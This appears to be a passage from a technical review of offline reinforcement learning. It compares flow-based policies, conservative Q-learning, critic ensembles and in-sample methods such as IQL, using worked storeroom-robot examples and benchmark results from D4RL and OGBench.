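A squared penalty can pull the policy towards an action that does not appear in the data. Suppose a robot faces a pillar, and half of the recorded runs steer left (−1) while the other half steer right (+1). The average squared distance to the recorded actions is 2 for steering either way, but only 1 for driving straight ahead (0) into the pillar. A Gaussian policy has a similar problem because it has a single peak. This matters in practice because people and mixtures of controllers often do the same task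 in different ways.

Flow matching, a technique from image generation, can represent several peaks. During training, the algorithm mixes a recorded action $a$ with random noise $z$ to get $(1-t)z + ta$, for a random $t$ between 0 and 1. A network learns to predict the direction $a - z$ from the mixture. To produce an action, the policy starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions in about ten small steps. Some noise samples end up at −1 and others at +1, with few in between.

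Such a policy is hard to improve with a critic, because the gradient has to pass back through all ten steps, which is slow and often unstable. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, avoid this by training the flow policy $\mu_\theta$ only to clone the data. A second policy, $\mu_\omega$, produces an action from the state and the noise in one step, and learns to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-Q(s,\mu_\omega(s,z)) + \alpha\,\lVert \mu_\omega(s,z) - \mu_\theta(s,z)\rVert^2\Big]$$

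The two policies receive the same noise, so the penalty pulls the second policy toward whichever turn the flow policy makes, left or right, and does not use the average of the two. Park and colleagues show that the penalty is also an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the actions have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A small departure from a recorded action therefore adds little to the penalty, even if the new action has no support in the data.

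"Flow Q-Learning" compares its method with others on 73 tasks. On the 50 OGBench tasks that don't use camera images, Flow Q-learning averaged about 44% success and ReBRAC 31%. The difference was large for moving two cubes (29% against 12%) and for a four-legged robot that moves a ball (60% against 0%). But ReBRAC did better in the largest ant maze (26% against 9%) and on D4RL's robot-hand tasks (a score of 59 against 52), so a more flexible policy isn't always an advantage.

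A year later, the comparison looked different. Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, compared their new method, QAM, with 13 others on 50 OGBench tasks, some of them harder than those in the 2025 comparison. Almost every method had ten critics and pessimistic targets. These are percentages of success:

| Method | All 50 tasks | Moving two cubes | Largest ant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
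| ReBRAC | 40 | about 9 | 57 |
| Flow Q-learning | 36 | 46 | 0 |
| QAM | 44 | 64 | 18 |

ReBRAC, which uses a simple Gaussian policy, now beat Flow Q-learning overall. Flexible policies still did much better at moving two cubes. For that task, Li and Levine had every method choose five actions at a time, which makes the distribution of recorded behaviour more complicated. The 2025 result was therefore probably due to both the flexible policy and the choice of tasks and training settings.

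QAM keeps the full multi-step flow. Its target policy weights each action's probability under the cloned policy by $e^{\tau Q(s,a)}$, where a larger $\tau$ means a looser constraint. Passing the critic's gradient back through the flow being trained is unstable, so QAM passes it back through the cloned flow instead.

In *Moment Matching Q-Learning*, Liang, Liu and Zhang (2026) use MMD, the same measure as BEAR, to train a flexible policy that needs only a few steps per action. They report an average score of 95.5 on D4RL's running tasks, compared with 87.9 for the best earlier method in their table. They took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so some of the difference may reflect different training conditions. On the robot-hand tasks, they report averages of 56.7 for their method and 55.4 for ReBRAC, but the individual task scores in the same table average 57.3 and 59.2, which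 puts ReBRAC ahead.

### How tight should the constraint be?

Because these methods keep the policy close to the data, it inherits some of the data's faults, but it can still do much better than the behaviour policy. On D4RL data from a half-trained Hopper agent, behaviour cloning scores 52.9 and ReBRAC scores 102.0. The constraint only limits which actions are available, and the policy can still learn from the critic to favour the better ones and stitch them together.

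The objection is stronger when the best actions are missing from the data or extremely rare. For such cases, Li and Levine loosened the constraint in QAM by adding a second network that can shift each action by a limited amount, much as BCQ does. Success on a button puzzle rose from 0% to 39%, but in the largest ant maze it fell from 18% to 3% or less. The average over all 50 tasks rose only from 44% to 46%.

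QAM's formula shows why. In the example of the robot at the shelves, a small modelling error might lead the cloned policy to give throwing the parcel a probability of 0.01%. The critic's estimate for a throw is still 8, although the true value is −10.

| $\tau$ | Lifts the parcel | Throws the parcel | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.01% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 72% | 3% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 55% | 44% | −1.7 |
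| 3 | 6% | 94% | −9.1 |

Raising $\tau$ loosens the constraint, which first favours the rare good action and then the even rarer bad one, the throw, because the critic overvalues it. If the critic had valued the throw correctly, a higher $\tau$ would only have helped. The best constraint strength therefore depends on how accurate the critic is for rare actions, which we can't determine from the dataset.

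The strength also matters a great deal in most of the experiments. In Li and Levine's tests, $\tau$ affected performance more than gradient clipping, the number of flow steps or the number of critics. Park and colleagues say that $\alpha$ has to be tuned for each environment. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, report stable performance across different weights on the Q-value, but their text gives the range as 0.5 to 1.0 and their figure caption gives it as 0.5 to 5.0. Only the wider range would be strong evidence that tuning is unnecessary.

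Tarasov and colleagues measured how much ReBRAC's score depends on the choice of penalty strengths. They calculated the best score to expect after training with several randomly chosen pairs of strengths and testing each resulting policy in the simulator. On the robot-hand tasks, the expected score rose from 44.1 with one pair to 58.6 with the best of ten. On the running tasks it rose from 62.0 to 75.6, and on the ant mazes from 67.9 to 79.9. These tests aren't possible in a strictly offline setting, so the score there might be closer to the first number in each case.

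## Lowering the value of uncertain actions

A constraint on the policy keeps it away from the critic's worst errors but leaves most of those errors in place. Pessimistic methods instead correct the critic and leave the policy free to choose any action. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions that the policy chooses more often than they appear in the data. Ensemble methods train several critics and lower an action's estimated value when the critics' estimates differ.

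### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added two terms to the critic's usual loss. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains the critic to minimize

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

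Here $y$ is the Bellman target, $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, and $\mu$ is the distribution of actions to penalize, usually close to those the current policy would choose. The first term pushes down the values of the penalized actions, the second pushes up the values of recorded actions, and the third is the ordinary regression.

For a lookup table, we can solve this exactly. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ to zero gives

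$$\alpha\big(\mu(a|s)-\pi_\beta(a|s)\big) + \pi_\beta(a|s)\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big) = 0$$

and dividing by $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose that the behaviour policy at the shelves leaves the parcel on the floor 90% of the time and lifts it 10% of the time, while $\mu$ has these proportions reversed. With $\alpha = 1$:

| Action | Target | $\pi_\beta$ | $\mu$ | Change | Estimate |
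|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on floor | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.89 | 1.89 |
| Lift onto shelf | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −8 | −3 |

The two changes average zero when weighted by the behaviour policy and −7.11 when weighted by $\mu$. Throwing the parcel never appears in the data, so no target counteracts the first term, which keeps lowering that action's estimate as long as training continues.

This example is harsher than CQL is in practice, because it holds $\mu$ fixed. In the main version of CQL, $\mu$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, so an action receives less of the penalty as its estimate falls. With this $\mu$, the estimates in the example settle at 1.41 for leaving the parcel on the floor and 1.29 for lifting it. The robot still wrongly leaves the parcel on the floor, but any $\alpha$ below 0.9 would give lifting the higher estimate.

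### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that, without the second term and with a large enough $\alpha$, every estimate in a recorded state is at most the action's true value. The second term weakens this guarantee. If $\mu$ matches the policy, the policy's *average* estimated value in each recorded state is still at most its true value, but individual actions can be overvalued. In the table, leaving the parcel on the floor is estimated at 1.89 but is worth 1, while the average under $\mu$ is −2.5, well below the true 4.6. The weaker guarantee is deliberate, because training a policy mostly uses this average, and bounding every action separately would lower the values more than necessary.

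The theorem requires the penalty to outweigh the sampling error in the targets. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state, so four times as much data halves the required $\alpha$. The proof also assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action a nonzero probability. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and to some very wide networks, but not to deep networks in general. If the policy is being trained at the same time, it must change slowly, which is partly why they use a low learning rate for it. The bound applies only to states in the dataset, and a deployed policy can reach others.

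CQL has no explicit policy constraint, but it ends up imposing one. Kumar and colleagues show that the policy with the highest CQL value is the one that maximizes its return in a model built from the dataset, minus a penalty of $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times the average over the states it visits of

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

At the shelves, this sum is 9 for a policy that always lifts the parcel and 0.11 for one that always leaves it on the floor. It depends on the proportions of the two actions in the dataset, not on the number of examples. A dataset with a million lifts and nine million parcels left on the floor would determine the value of lifting almost exactly, but for a given $\alpha$, CQL would penalize lifting as much as it would with one lift and nine parcels left on the floor.

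To check whether the bound holds with real networks, Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with actual returns on three Hopper datasets. CQL underestimated the returns by 7 to 43. Without the second term, it underestimated them by 23 to 157. BEAR overestimated them by 4 to 1,399. Taking the lowest of 20 critics' estimates, without any other correction, gave overestimates of about 2,500 to 885,000.

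### Strong results and a complaint

In the original experiments, CQL did best on mixed data. On the running tasks, it roughly matched the best earlier methods when the data came from a single policy. On Hopper data that was half random and half expert, it scored 110.5, while no earlier method exceeded 11.1. In the medium and large ant mazes, which require stitching, it scored between 14.9 and 61.2, while the earlier methods almost always scored 0. When trained on only 1% of an online agent's data, it scored 14,012 on the Atari game Q\*bert, compared with 384 for the best alternative.

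Some of these results have been hard to reproduce. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) reports a failure to match the ant-maze scores despite extensive tuning. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) reports a failure to fully reproduce the robot-hand scores. Even in the original results, behaviour cloning outscored the better version of CQL on one pen-handling dataset, 56.9 to 40.3.

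The main criticism of CQL is that it undervalues good actions along with bad ones. An and colleagues found that, on data from half-trained agents, CQL chose actions closer to the recorded ones than their ensemble methods did. It also scored 46.9 on HalfCheetah, where the ensembles scored about 66. These results fit the criticism, although the methods differ in other ways too.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reviews fixes that other researchers proposed between 2021 and 2024. Some, including *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), estimate the behaviour policy so that they can lower the values of unseen actions by less. Others add a network that estimates quantiles of the return or the value of each state. These methods take longer to train and have more settings to tune, and those that estimate the behaviour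 policy are also affected by errors in that estimate.

### Using more of each recorded run

The 2026 repair, conservative Peng's Q(λ) or CPQL, needs no extra network. It keeps the CQL penalty but replaces the one-step Bellman target with a mixture of longer ones. The $n$-step target adds up the next $n$ recorded rewards and only then uses the critic:

$$G_n = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n Q\big(s_n, \pi(s_n)\big), \qquad G = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n\ge 1}\lambda^{n-1} G_n$$

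With $\lambda = 0$, this is the ordinary target. As $\lambda$ rises, the recorded rewards count for more and the critic's estimates for less. In the storeroom data, the only run that carries the parcel in from the door then leaves it on the floor, for a discounted return of 0.9. The target for carrying it in, before any penalty, is therefore:

| $\lambda$ | If the critic values a throw at 8 | If the critic values a throw correctly |
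|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.05 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.53 | 1.26 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the error from the throw shrinks from 2.7 to 1.35, and carrying the parcel in still has a higher value than dropping it at the door, which is worth 2. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the error nearly disappears, but the robot drops the parcel at the door because the target mostly reflects what the behaviour policy went on to do.

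In general, the values converge to those of a mixed policy that follows the behaviour policy a fraction $\lambda$ of the time. They also converge faster. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each pass multiplies the distance from the final values by 0.99 when $\lambda = 0$, but by about 0.91 when $\lambda = 0.9$, so cutting that distance to a tenth takes 24 passes instead of 229.

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) treats multi-step returns and pessimism as responses to different problems, including bias from bootstrapping and overestimation from extrapolation. CPQL combines them so that a milder penalty is enough. The paper reports that CPQL consistently beats one-step methods on D4RL and works across a wide range of $\alpha$, whereas CQL is sensitive to $\alpha$. It also proves that the mixed policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. But the multi-step target corrects the critic by drawing its values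 towards those of the behaviour policy, so this should do more harm when the recorded behaviour is poor.

### Why critics disagree away from the data

CQL doesn't require a measure of how reliable an estimate is. An ensemble is meant to provide one, using several critics with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights.

Training pulls all the critics towards the same targets at recorded pairs, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. For very wide networks, the analysis by Ghasemipour and colleagues makes this precise. Let $X$ be the recorded state-action pairs, $y$ their targets, and $Q_i^{(0)}$ the output of critic $i$ before training. After fitting the targets, its estimate at a new pair $x$ is

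$$Q_i(x) = C\,y + \Big(Q_i^{(0)}(x) - C\,Q_i^{(0)}(X)\Big)$$

where $C$ describes how strongly training at each recorded pair affects the estimate at $x$. The first part is the same for every critic. The part in brackets is whatever remains of the random starting function. It vanishes at recorded pairs, and where $C$ is close to zero it is almost the entire initial difference between the critics. The spread of the estimates therefore indicates how little the data determine a value, which researchers call *epistemic uncertainty*.

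A simple way to use the spread is to take the lowest estimate. If the estimates of $N$ critics are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then, in the approximation that An and colleagues use,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{j} Q_j\Big] \approx m - \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution and $\pi$ is the number 3.14159. For $N = 2$, the fraction is 1.607/2.215 = 0.726, and the penalty is 0.60σ. For $N = 10$, it is 9.607/10.215 = 0.941, and the penalty is 1.56σ. This is the effect that made the maximum over unseen actions too high, used in reverse.

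Suppose the critics' estimates for throwing the parcel have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, and those for lifting it have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.2:

| Critics | Penalty | Value of throwing | Value of lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60σ | 6.80 | 4.88 |
| 10 | 1.56σ | 4.88 | 4.69 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 3.49 | 4.55 |
| 500 | 3.03σ | 1.94 | 4.39 |

Ten critics aren't quite enough to rule out the throw, but fifty are. Lifting may be rare in the data, but its value hardly changes because the critics' estimates of it are similar. The penalty grows slowly with the number of critics, less than doubling from 10 to 500.

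### Five hundred critics, or fewer that differ more

Soft actor-critic normally uses the lower of two critics' estimates. An and colleagues introduced SAC-N, which uses the minimum of $N$ critics' estimates in both the Bellman target and the actor's objective. They found that, on HalfCheetah data with ten critics, the estimates for random actions had a larger spread and a larger penalty than those for the behaviour policy's actions throughout training.

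SAC-N did very well on the running tasks but sometimes needed a very large ensemble. Five critics or fewer were enough on datasets that included an agent's learning history, but several Hopper datasets needed 200 to 500. This helps explain why 20 critics overestimated so badly in Kumar and colleagues' Hopper tests.

An and colleagues traced the problem to critics whose values slope in the same direction. Suppose all the critics agree on the value of a recorded action $a$. The variance of their estimates a distance $k$ away, in direction $w$, is then approximately

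$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^\top\, \mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\, w$$

If every critic has a slope of 1 in that direction, they all predict a value 0.5 higher at a distance of 0.5. Because their predictions match, the penalty is zero, whatever the true value is. Adding critics helps only if some of them happen to have different slopes.

An and colleagues' second method, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), adds a loss term that penalizes similarity between the critics' slopes at recorded actions. In the table, the running-task column averages results over 18 datasets, and the pen task has only 5,000 transitions of human demonstrations. They measured the methods' computing requirements on Hopper, using 500 critics for SAC-N.

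| Method | Running tasks | Pen, human data | Seconds per 1,000 updates | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.4 | 1.3 GB |
| CQL, rerun | 73.7 | 35.2 | 38.2 | 1.4 GB |
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 9.5 | 44.1 | 5.1 GB |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 52.1 | 30.8 | 1.8 GB |

EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics on the Hopper tasks and was faster than CQL. It also fixed SAC-N's failure on the small pen dataset. However, the loss forces the critics to disagree near the data, so their disagreement no longer measures only uncertainty. By the formula above, the spread grows in proportion to $k$, so EDAC's penalty acts partly like a penalty on distance from the recorded actions.

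### How shared targets can produce optimism

SAC-N and EDAC train every critic on the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that this can raise values instead of lowering them. They compare two ways of training an ensemble. With *shared targets*, each critic learns from the mean of the ensemble's estimates minus their standard deviation. With *independent targets*, each critic learns only from its own estimate of the next state's value, and the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation afterwards.

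The danger comes from generalization, because raising a network's estimate at one state-action pair can lower it at another. Suppose the critics' estimates at two next-step pairs, A and B, would have standard deviations of 1 and 4 without bootstrapping, and that raising the estimate used in B's target by 1 lowers the estimate at A by 0.5.

With shared targets, pessimism lowers the estimate used in B's target by 4, which *raises* the estimate at A by 2. Subtracting A's own standard deviation of 1 still leaves its value 1 higher than it would be without pessimism. With independent targets, each critic's deviation at A is its original deviation there minus half its deviation at B. If these two deviations are unrelated, the standard deviation at A is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$, which the algorithm then subtracts. Because a standard deviation can't be negative, this subtraction can never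 raise the value.

To check that this can happen, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear critics. They discarded those in which the values could diverge, and 221 of the rest produced an optimistic value for at least one of the 25 transitions. This shows that the problem is easy to construct, but not how often it arises in real datasets.

Their algorithm, MSG, uses independent targets and trains the policy on the mean of the critics' estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation, usually 4 or 8. Because the multiple is set directly, the strength of the penalty doesn't depend on the number of critics. Subtracting four standard deviations by taking the minimum would require about 19,000 critics, according to the formula for the minimum. The table gives average scores over two datasets for each size of ant maze. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), an in-sample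 method, was the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

| Method | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, as reported | 57.5 | 15.4 |
| IQL, as reported | 70.6 | 43.6 |
| MSG, 4 critics | 83.0 | 52.5 |
| MSG, 64 critics | 89.1 | 72.0 |

Ghasemipour and colleagues changed only two lines of MSG's code to replace the independent targets with shared ones. MSG then failed completely on these mazes with either 4 or 64 critics, which is strong evidence for using independent targets on tasks with long chains of bootstrapping.

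On the running tasks, taking a shared minimum over 4 critics worked as well as MSG, but with 64 critics the scores fell sharply on 7 of 12 datasets. SAC-N did well on the same kind of task with a shared minimum over as many as 500 critics. The results probably differ because An and colleagues chose $N$ separately for each dataset. The best $N$ ranged from a handful to hundreds, so a fixed 64 would be far too many for some of those datasets.

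### When agreement misleads

An ensemble can detect only the errors that its members don't share. In the earlier example of a lift that works only half the time but succeeded in its one recorded attempt, every critic would give lifting the same inflated value, so adding more critics would not help. The same is true if the architecture makes all the critics extrapolate in the same direction, as in the Hopper experiments with aligned slopes.

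Ghasemipour and colleagues found that ensembles could fail on narrow datasets collected only from experts. They suggest that critics trained without any poor actions can't predict a useful range of values for them. They added a CQL-style penalty for such cases, and it also helped on Hopper and Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, where small deviations can have large consequences. Three of the four best 64-critic settings for the medium and large ant mazes included some of this penalty, so MSG's results there do not come from disagreement between critics alone.

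Independent critics are also slow to train. On Ghasemipour and colleagues' hardware, MSG with 64 critics trained at 11% of the speed of a single critic, while CQL ran at 27%. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried three faster kinds of ensemble from supervised learning. In one, the critics share all but the last layer, and 64 critics run at 88% of single-critic speed. All three were unreliable on the ant mazes and failed with most settings. Critics that share most of their weights probably make mostly the same errors.

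This matters more for large models. Ghasemipour and colleagues used networks about one-sixtieth the size of those in competing methods so that they could run full ensembles on a second benchmark, RL Unplugged. MSG matched or beat those methods on every task except making a simulated humanoid run, which seemed to need the larger networks.

### Cheaper signals of uncertainty

In recent work, Zhang and colleagues try to detect uncertain value estimates without a large ensemble, using only the two critics that most actor-critic methods already have. Their lower bound is the mean of the two estimates minus $\beta$ times half the gap between them, which equals the lower estimate at their setting of $\beta = 1$. Their new step is to shift the policy's chosen action a limited distance in the direction that raises this bound most, then evaluate the shifted action in the Bellman target. They report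 that on D4RL this improves both TD3+BC and a method with a diffusion policy.

The lower bound on an action's value can be higher because both critics overvalue the action, so the shift may not lead to less uncertain actions as intended. The convergence proof assumes that the shifted action is less uncertain. The formula for the shift relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small shifts, but the shift starts at a length of about 1.4 and shrinks to zero during training.

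*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) uses distance instead of disagreement to measure uncertainty. Its method, Geo-IQL, calculates the average distance from each recorded state-action pair to its ten nearest neighbours in the dataset. The 30% of pairs with the closest neighbours incur no penalty. For the rest, the method reduces the reward by a penalty that grows faster than the distance. Wanjari argues that if values can't change too quickly from one pair to another, the error at a new pair is limited by that pair's distance from the data. The right size for the penalty then depends on how quickly values can change, which can't be read directly from the dataset.

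Because the dataset is fixed, Geo-IQL computes every penalty once, before training, and runs at about the same speed as IQL. But this means the penalties apply only to recorded pairs. IQL never uses unseen actions in its targets, so Geo-IQL lowers the value of isolated data points and does not directly correct the value of an action like the throw.

Wanjari tested Geo-IQL on three D4RL datasets with five random seeds each. On Hopper, it averaged 98.9, compared with 80.1 for IQL, and its standard deviation was 5.3, compared with 21.8. The differences on HalfCheetah and Walker2d were small compared with the variation between seeds. He also trained both methods on hospital records of sepsis patients. Geo-IQL's choices matched the clinicians' 86% of the time in the last steps of treatment, compared with 75% for IQL, but its overall agreement with them was lower, at 64% compared with 69%. Geo-IQL's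 critic assigned slightly higher values to its own policy's choices than to the clinicians', while IQL's critic assigned slightly lower values to its own policy's choices. None of these measures shows whether patients would do better, and the critics' comparisons depend on the same kind of value estimate that pessimism is meant to correct.

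## Learning values only from actions in the data

Policy constraints and pessimism both let the critic evaluate unseen actions during training, then try to limit the resulting errors. BCQ scores whatever actions its generative model proposes, and CQL has to evaluate an action before it can lower that action's value. In-sample learning uses only recorded actions in its targets. The critic may still overestimate an unseen action, but the error can't spread to other estimates through the targets.

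Improving on the data seems to require a maximum over actions, but in continuous problems most states have only one recorded action. One approach is to learn the behaviour policy's values and take the maximum only once, at the end. Another is to estimate the maximum from the recorded actions of many similar states.

### Improving once and stopping

To value the behaviour policy, the learner uses the action $a'$ that the policy actually took next:

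$$r + \gamma Q(s',a')$$

The Q-function can be trained with the target from SARSA, an older online algorithm, which uses the next action recorded in the data. Once the Q-function has converged, a single extraction step turns it into a better policy, and training ends. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared this *one-step* method with multi-step and iterative versions. The multi-step version repeats the full cycle of evaluation and improvement, while the iterative version alternates small updates to the critic and the policy, as most actor-critic methods do. All three used the same penalty on KL divergence from the behaviour policy.

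| D4RL dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained agent | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Walker2d, half-trained agent | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained agent | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, random actions | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain the one-step method's advantage by treating the critic's error at each state-action pair as a hidden extra reward. A policy's estimated value is then its true value plus the hidden rewards it would collect. Each round of improvement moves the policy towards larger hidden rewards, which tend to lie where the data are sparse. The one-step method limits this movement by improving the policy only once.

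They checked the explanation on HalfCheetah by training new critics from scratch on independent data from the same behaviour policy. These critics also became less accurate as the learned policy moved away from the data, but they didn't have the same upward bias. The bias therefore came largely from repeatedly optimizing against the same data and critic.

The result reverses on random data, probably because broad coverage keeps the errors small while the values of random behaviour give little guidance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the one-step method did better again after they mixed in surprisingly little data from the half-trained agent. In *You Only Evaluate Once*, Goo and Niekum (2021) introduced a different one-step algorithm that was competitive on part of D4RL, and proposed it as a baseline that iterative methods should beat.

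Even one improvement can go wrong if it searches over every action. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, studied problems with a short list of possible actions, where the deployed policy simply takes the one with the highest value. To stop it from taking an overvalued unseen action, they added a ranking penalty during training. For a recorded action $a$ and each alternative $a_i$, the penalty is

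$$\max\big(Q(s,a_i) - Q(s,a) + \nu,\; 0\big)^2$$

With a margin $\nu$ of 1, the penalty is 16 when a throw is valued at 8 and the recorded lift at 5. It disappears only when the lift's value exceeds the throw's by at least 1. The penalty has more weight in states that led to high returns, so that training doesn't favour bad actions merely because they are common. Gulcehre and colleagues reported better results than other offline methods on the Atari datasets of RL Unplugged. Their method evaluates unseen actions, much as CQL does, but only to lower those actions' values and never in a Bellman target.

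A single round of policy improvement can miss a better policy, as in the storeroom example. Suppose again that the behaviour policy leaves the parcel on the floor 90% of the time and lifts it onto a shelf 10% of the time. Arriving at the shelves is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and carrying the parcel in is worth 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26. Dropping it at the door is worth 2, so the improved policy does that and never reaches the shelves, where it would have lifted the parcel. A second round of evaluation would fix this, and longer tasks may need many rounds.

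### Estimating a maximum without searching for it

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way to get the effect of many rounds from recorded actions alone. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) replaces the maximum with an *expectile*, a kind of lopsided average. The $\tau$-expectile of a random quantity $x$ is the number $m$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(x<m)|\,(x-m)^2\,\big]$$

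where $\mathbb{1}(x<m)$ is 1 if $x$ is below $m$ and 0 otherwise. Squared errors above $m$ have weight $\tau$, and those below it have weight $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the two weights are equal and $m$ is the ordinary mean.

Take four equally common actions with values 0, 0, 0 and 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tau(1-m) = 3(1-\tau)m$, so

$$m = \frac{\tau}{\tau + 3(1-\tau)}$$

| $\tau$ | Expectile of 0, 0, 0, 1 |
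|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 |

IQL trains three networks: a state value $V(s)$, a Q-function and a policy. Their losses are

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(Q(s,a)<V(s))|\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\,\big]$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

$$L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

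Minimising the loss for $V$ trains it to estimate how good a state is if the agent takes one of the better recorded actions there, and minimising the loss for $Q$ carries that estimate back one step. Repeating both updates carries values back over many steps, as in ordinary Q-learning. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, with exact fitting, $V$ never exceeds the best value achievable using only actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes, and that it approaches this value as $\tau$ approaches 1.

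In the storeroom with its 90:10 split, setting $\tau = 0.9$ gives the shelves a value of 3, so carrying the parcel in is worth 2.7, which is more than dropping it at the door. With $\tau = 0.7$, the shelves are worth only 1.82, so the robot drops the parcel at the door.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this in a small U-shaped maze, using one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The one-step method's values shrank too quickly with distance from the goal and gave a poor policy. IQL with $\tau = 0.95$ learned values close to the optimal ones.

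Setting $\tau$ near 1 can cause overestimation. At 0.99, an estimate above $V$ has 99 times the weight of one below it. The critic's estimates contain errors even for recorded actions, so this weighting favors overestimates. IQL uses the lower of two critics' estimates to offset this, but *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high $\tau$ still reduced IQL's total return by 16.2%.

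### Good actions and good luck

IQL uses $V$ because Bellman targets vary both with the actions the behaviour policy took and with the random outcomes of the same action. Applying the expectile directly to these targets would favour lucky outcomes, which an agent cannot choose, as well as better actions.

Suppose a conveyor belt delivers the parcel to a place worth 10 half the time and loses it otherwise, while a trolley always reaches a place worth 6. Ignoring the discount, the 0.9-expectile of the belt's targets is 9, so the belt looks better. IQL instead fits its Q-function with an ordinary squared error, which averages the belt's outcomes to 5. It then takes the expectile over the two actions' values, 5 and 6, which is 5.9 if both actions are equally common in the data.

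The averaging works only if the data contain both outcomes, so in-sample learning doesn't correct the model bias from a single lucky run.

Some later methods give up this protection for simplicity. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) describes GCIVL, a method in OGBench that fits $V$ directly with the expectile loss and has no Q-function. Omitting the Q-function should be harmless where actions have predictable results. *ROVE* (2026) does something similar for real humanoid robots, where a recovery that succeeds by chance raises the estimated value as much as a skilful one. Over three rounds of training, its success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. Each round also added new robot runs and human corrections, so the value loss accounts for only part of the gain.

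### Copying the better actions more often

IQL's third loss is *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), which is behaviour cloning that gives more weight to actions with higher advantages. The advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ measures how much an action's estimated value exceeds the state's. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) used the method online, alternating it with data collection and computing advantages from observed returns.

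At the shelves, with $V = 3$, lifting the parcel has an advantage of 2 and leaving it on the floor has an advantage of −2. With $\beta = 1$, their weights are 7.39 and 0.14, and the robot lifts the parcel 86% of the time instead of 10%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it lifts the parcel 45% of the time, and with $\beta = 0$ the method is plain cloning. The values don't depend on the policy, so the policy can be trained after they have converged.

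In the original experiments, IQL averaged 76.9 on nine running datasets, about the same as CQL (77.6) and the one-step method (76.1). On the six ant mazes, which require stitching, IQL averaged 63.0, CQL 50.6 and the one-step method 20.9. A million updates took 20 minutes with IQL and 80 minutes with CQL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators* (2022) notes that the IQL paper's tables give different scores for the mazes. For one large maze, the offline score is 39.6 in one table and 25.5 in another, although the totals are close.

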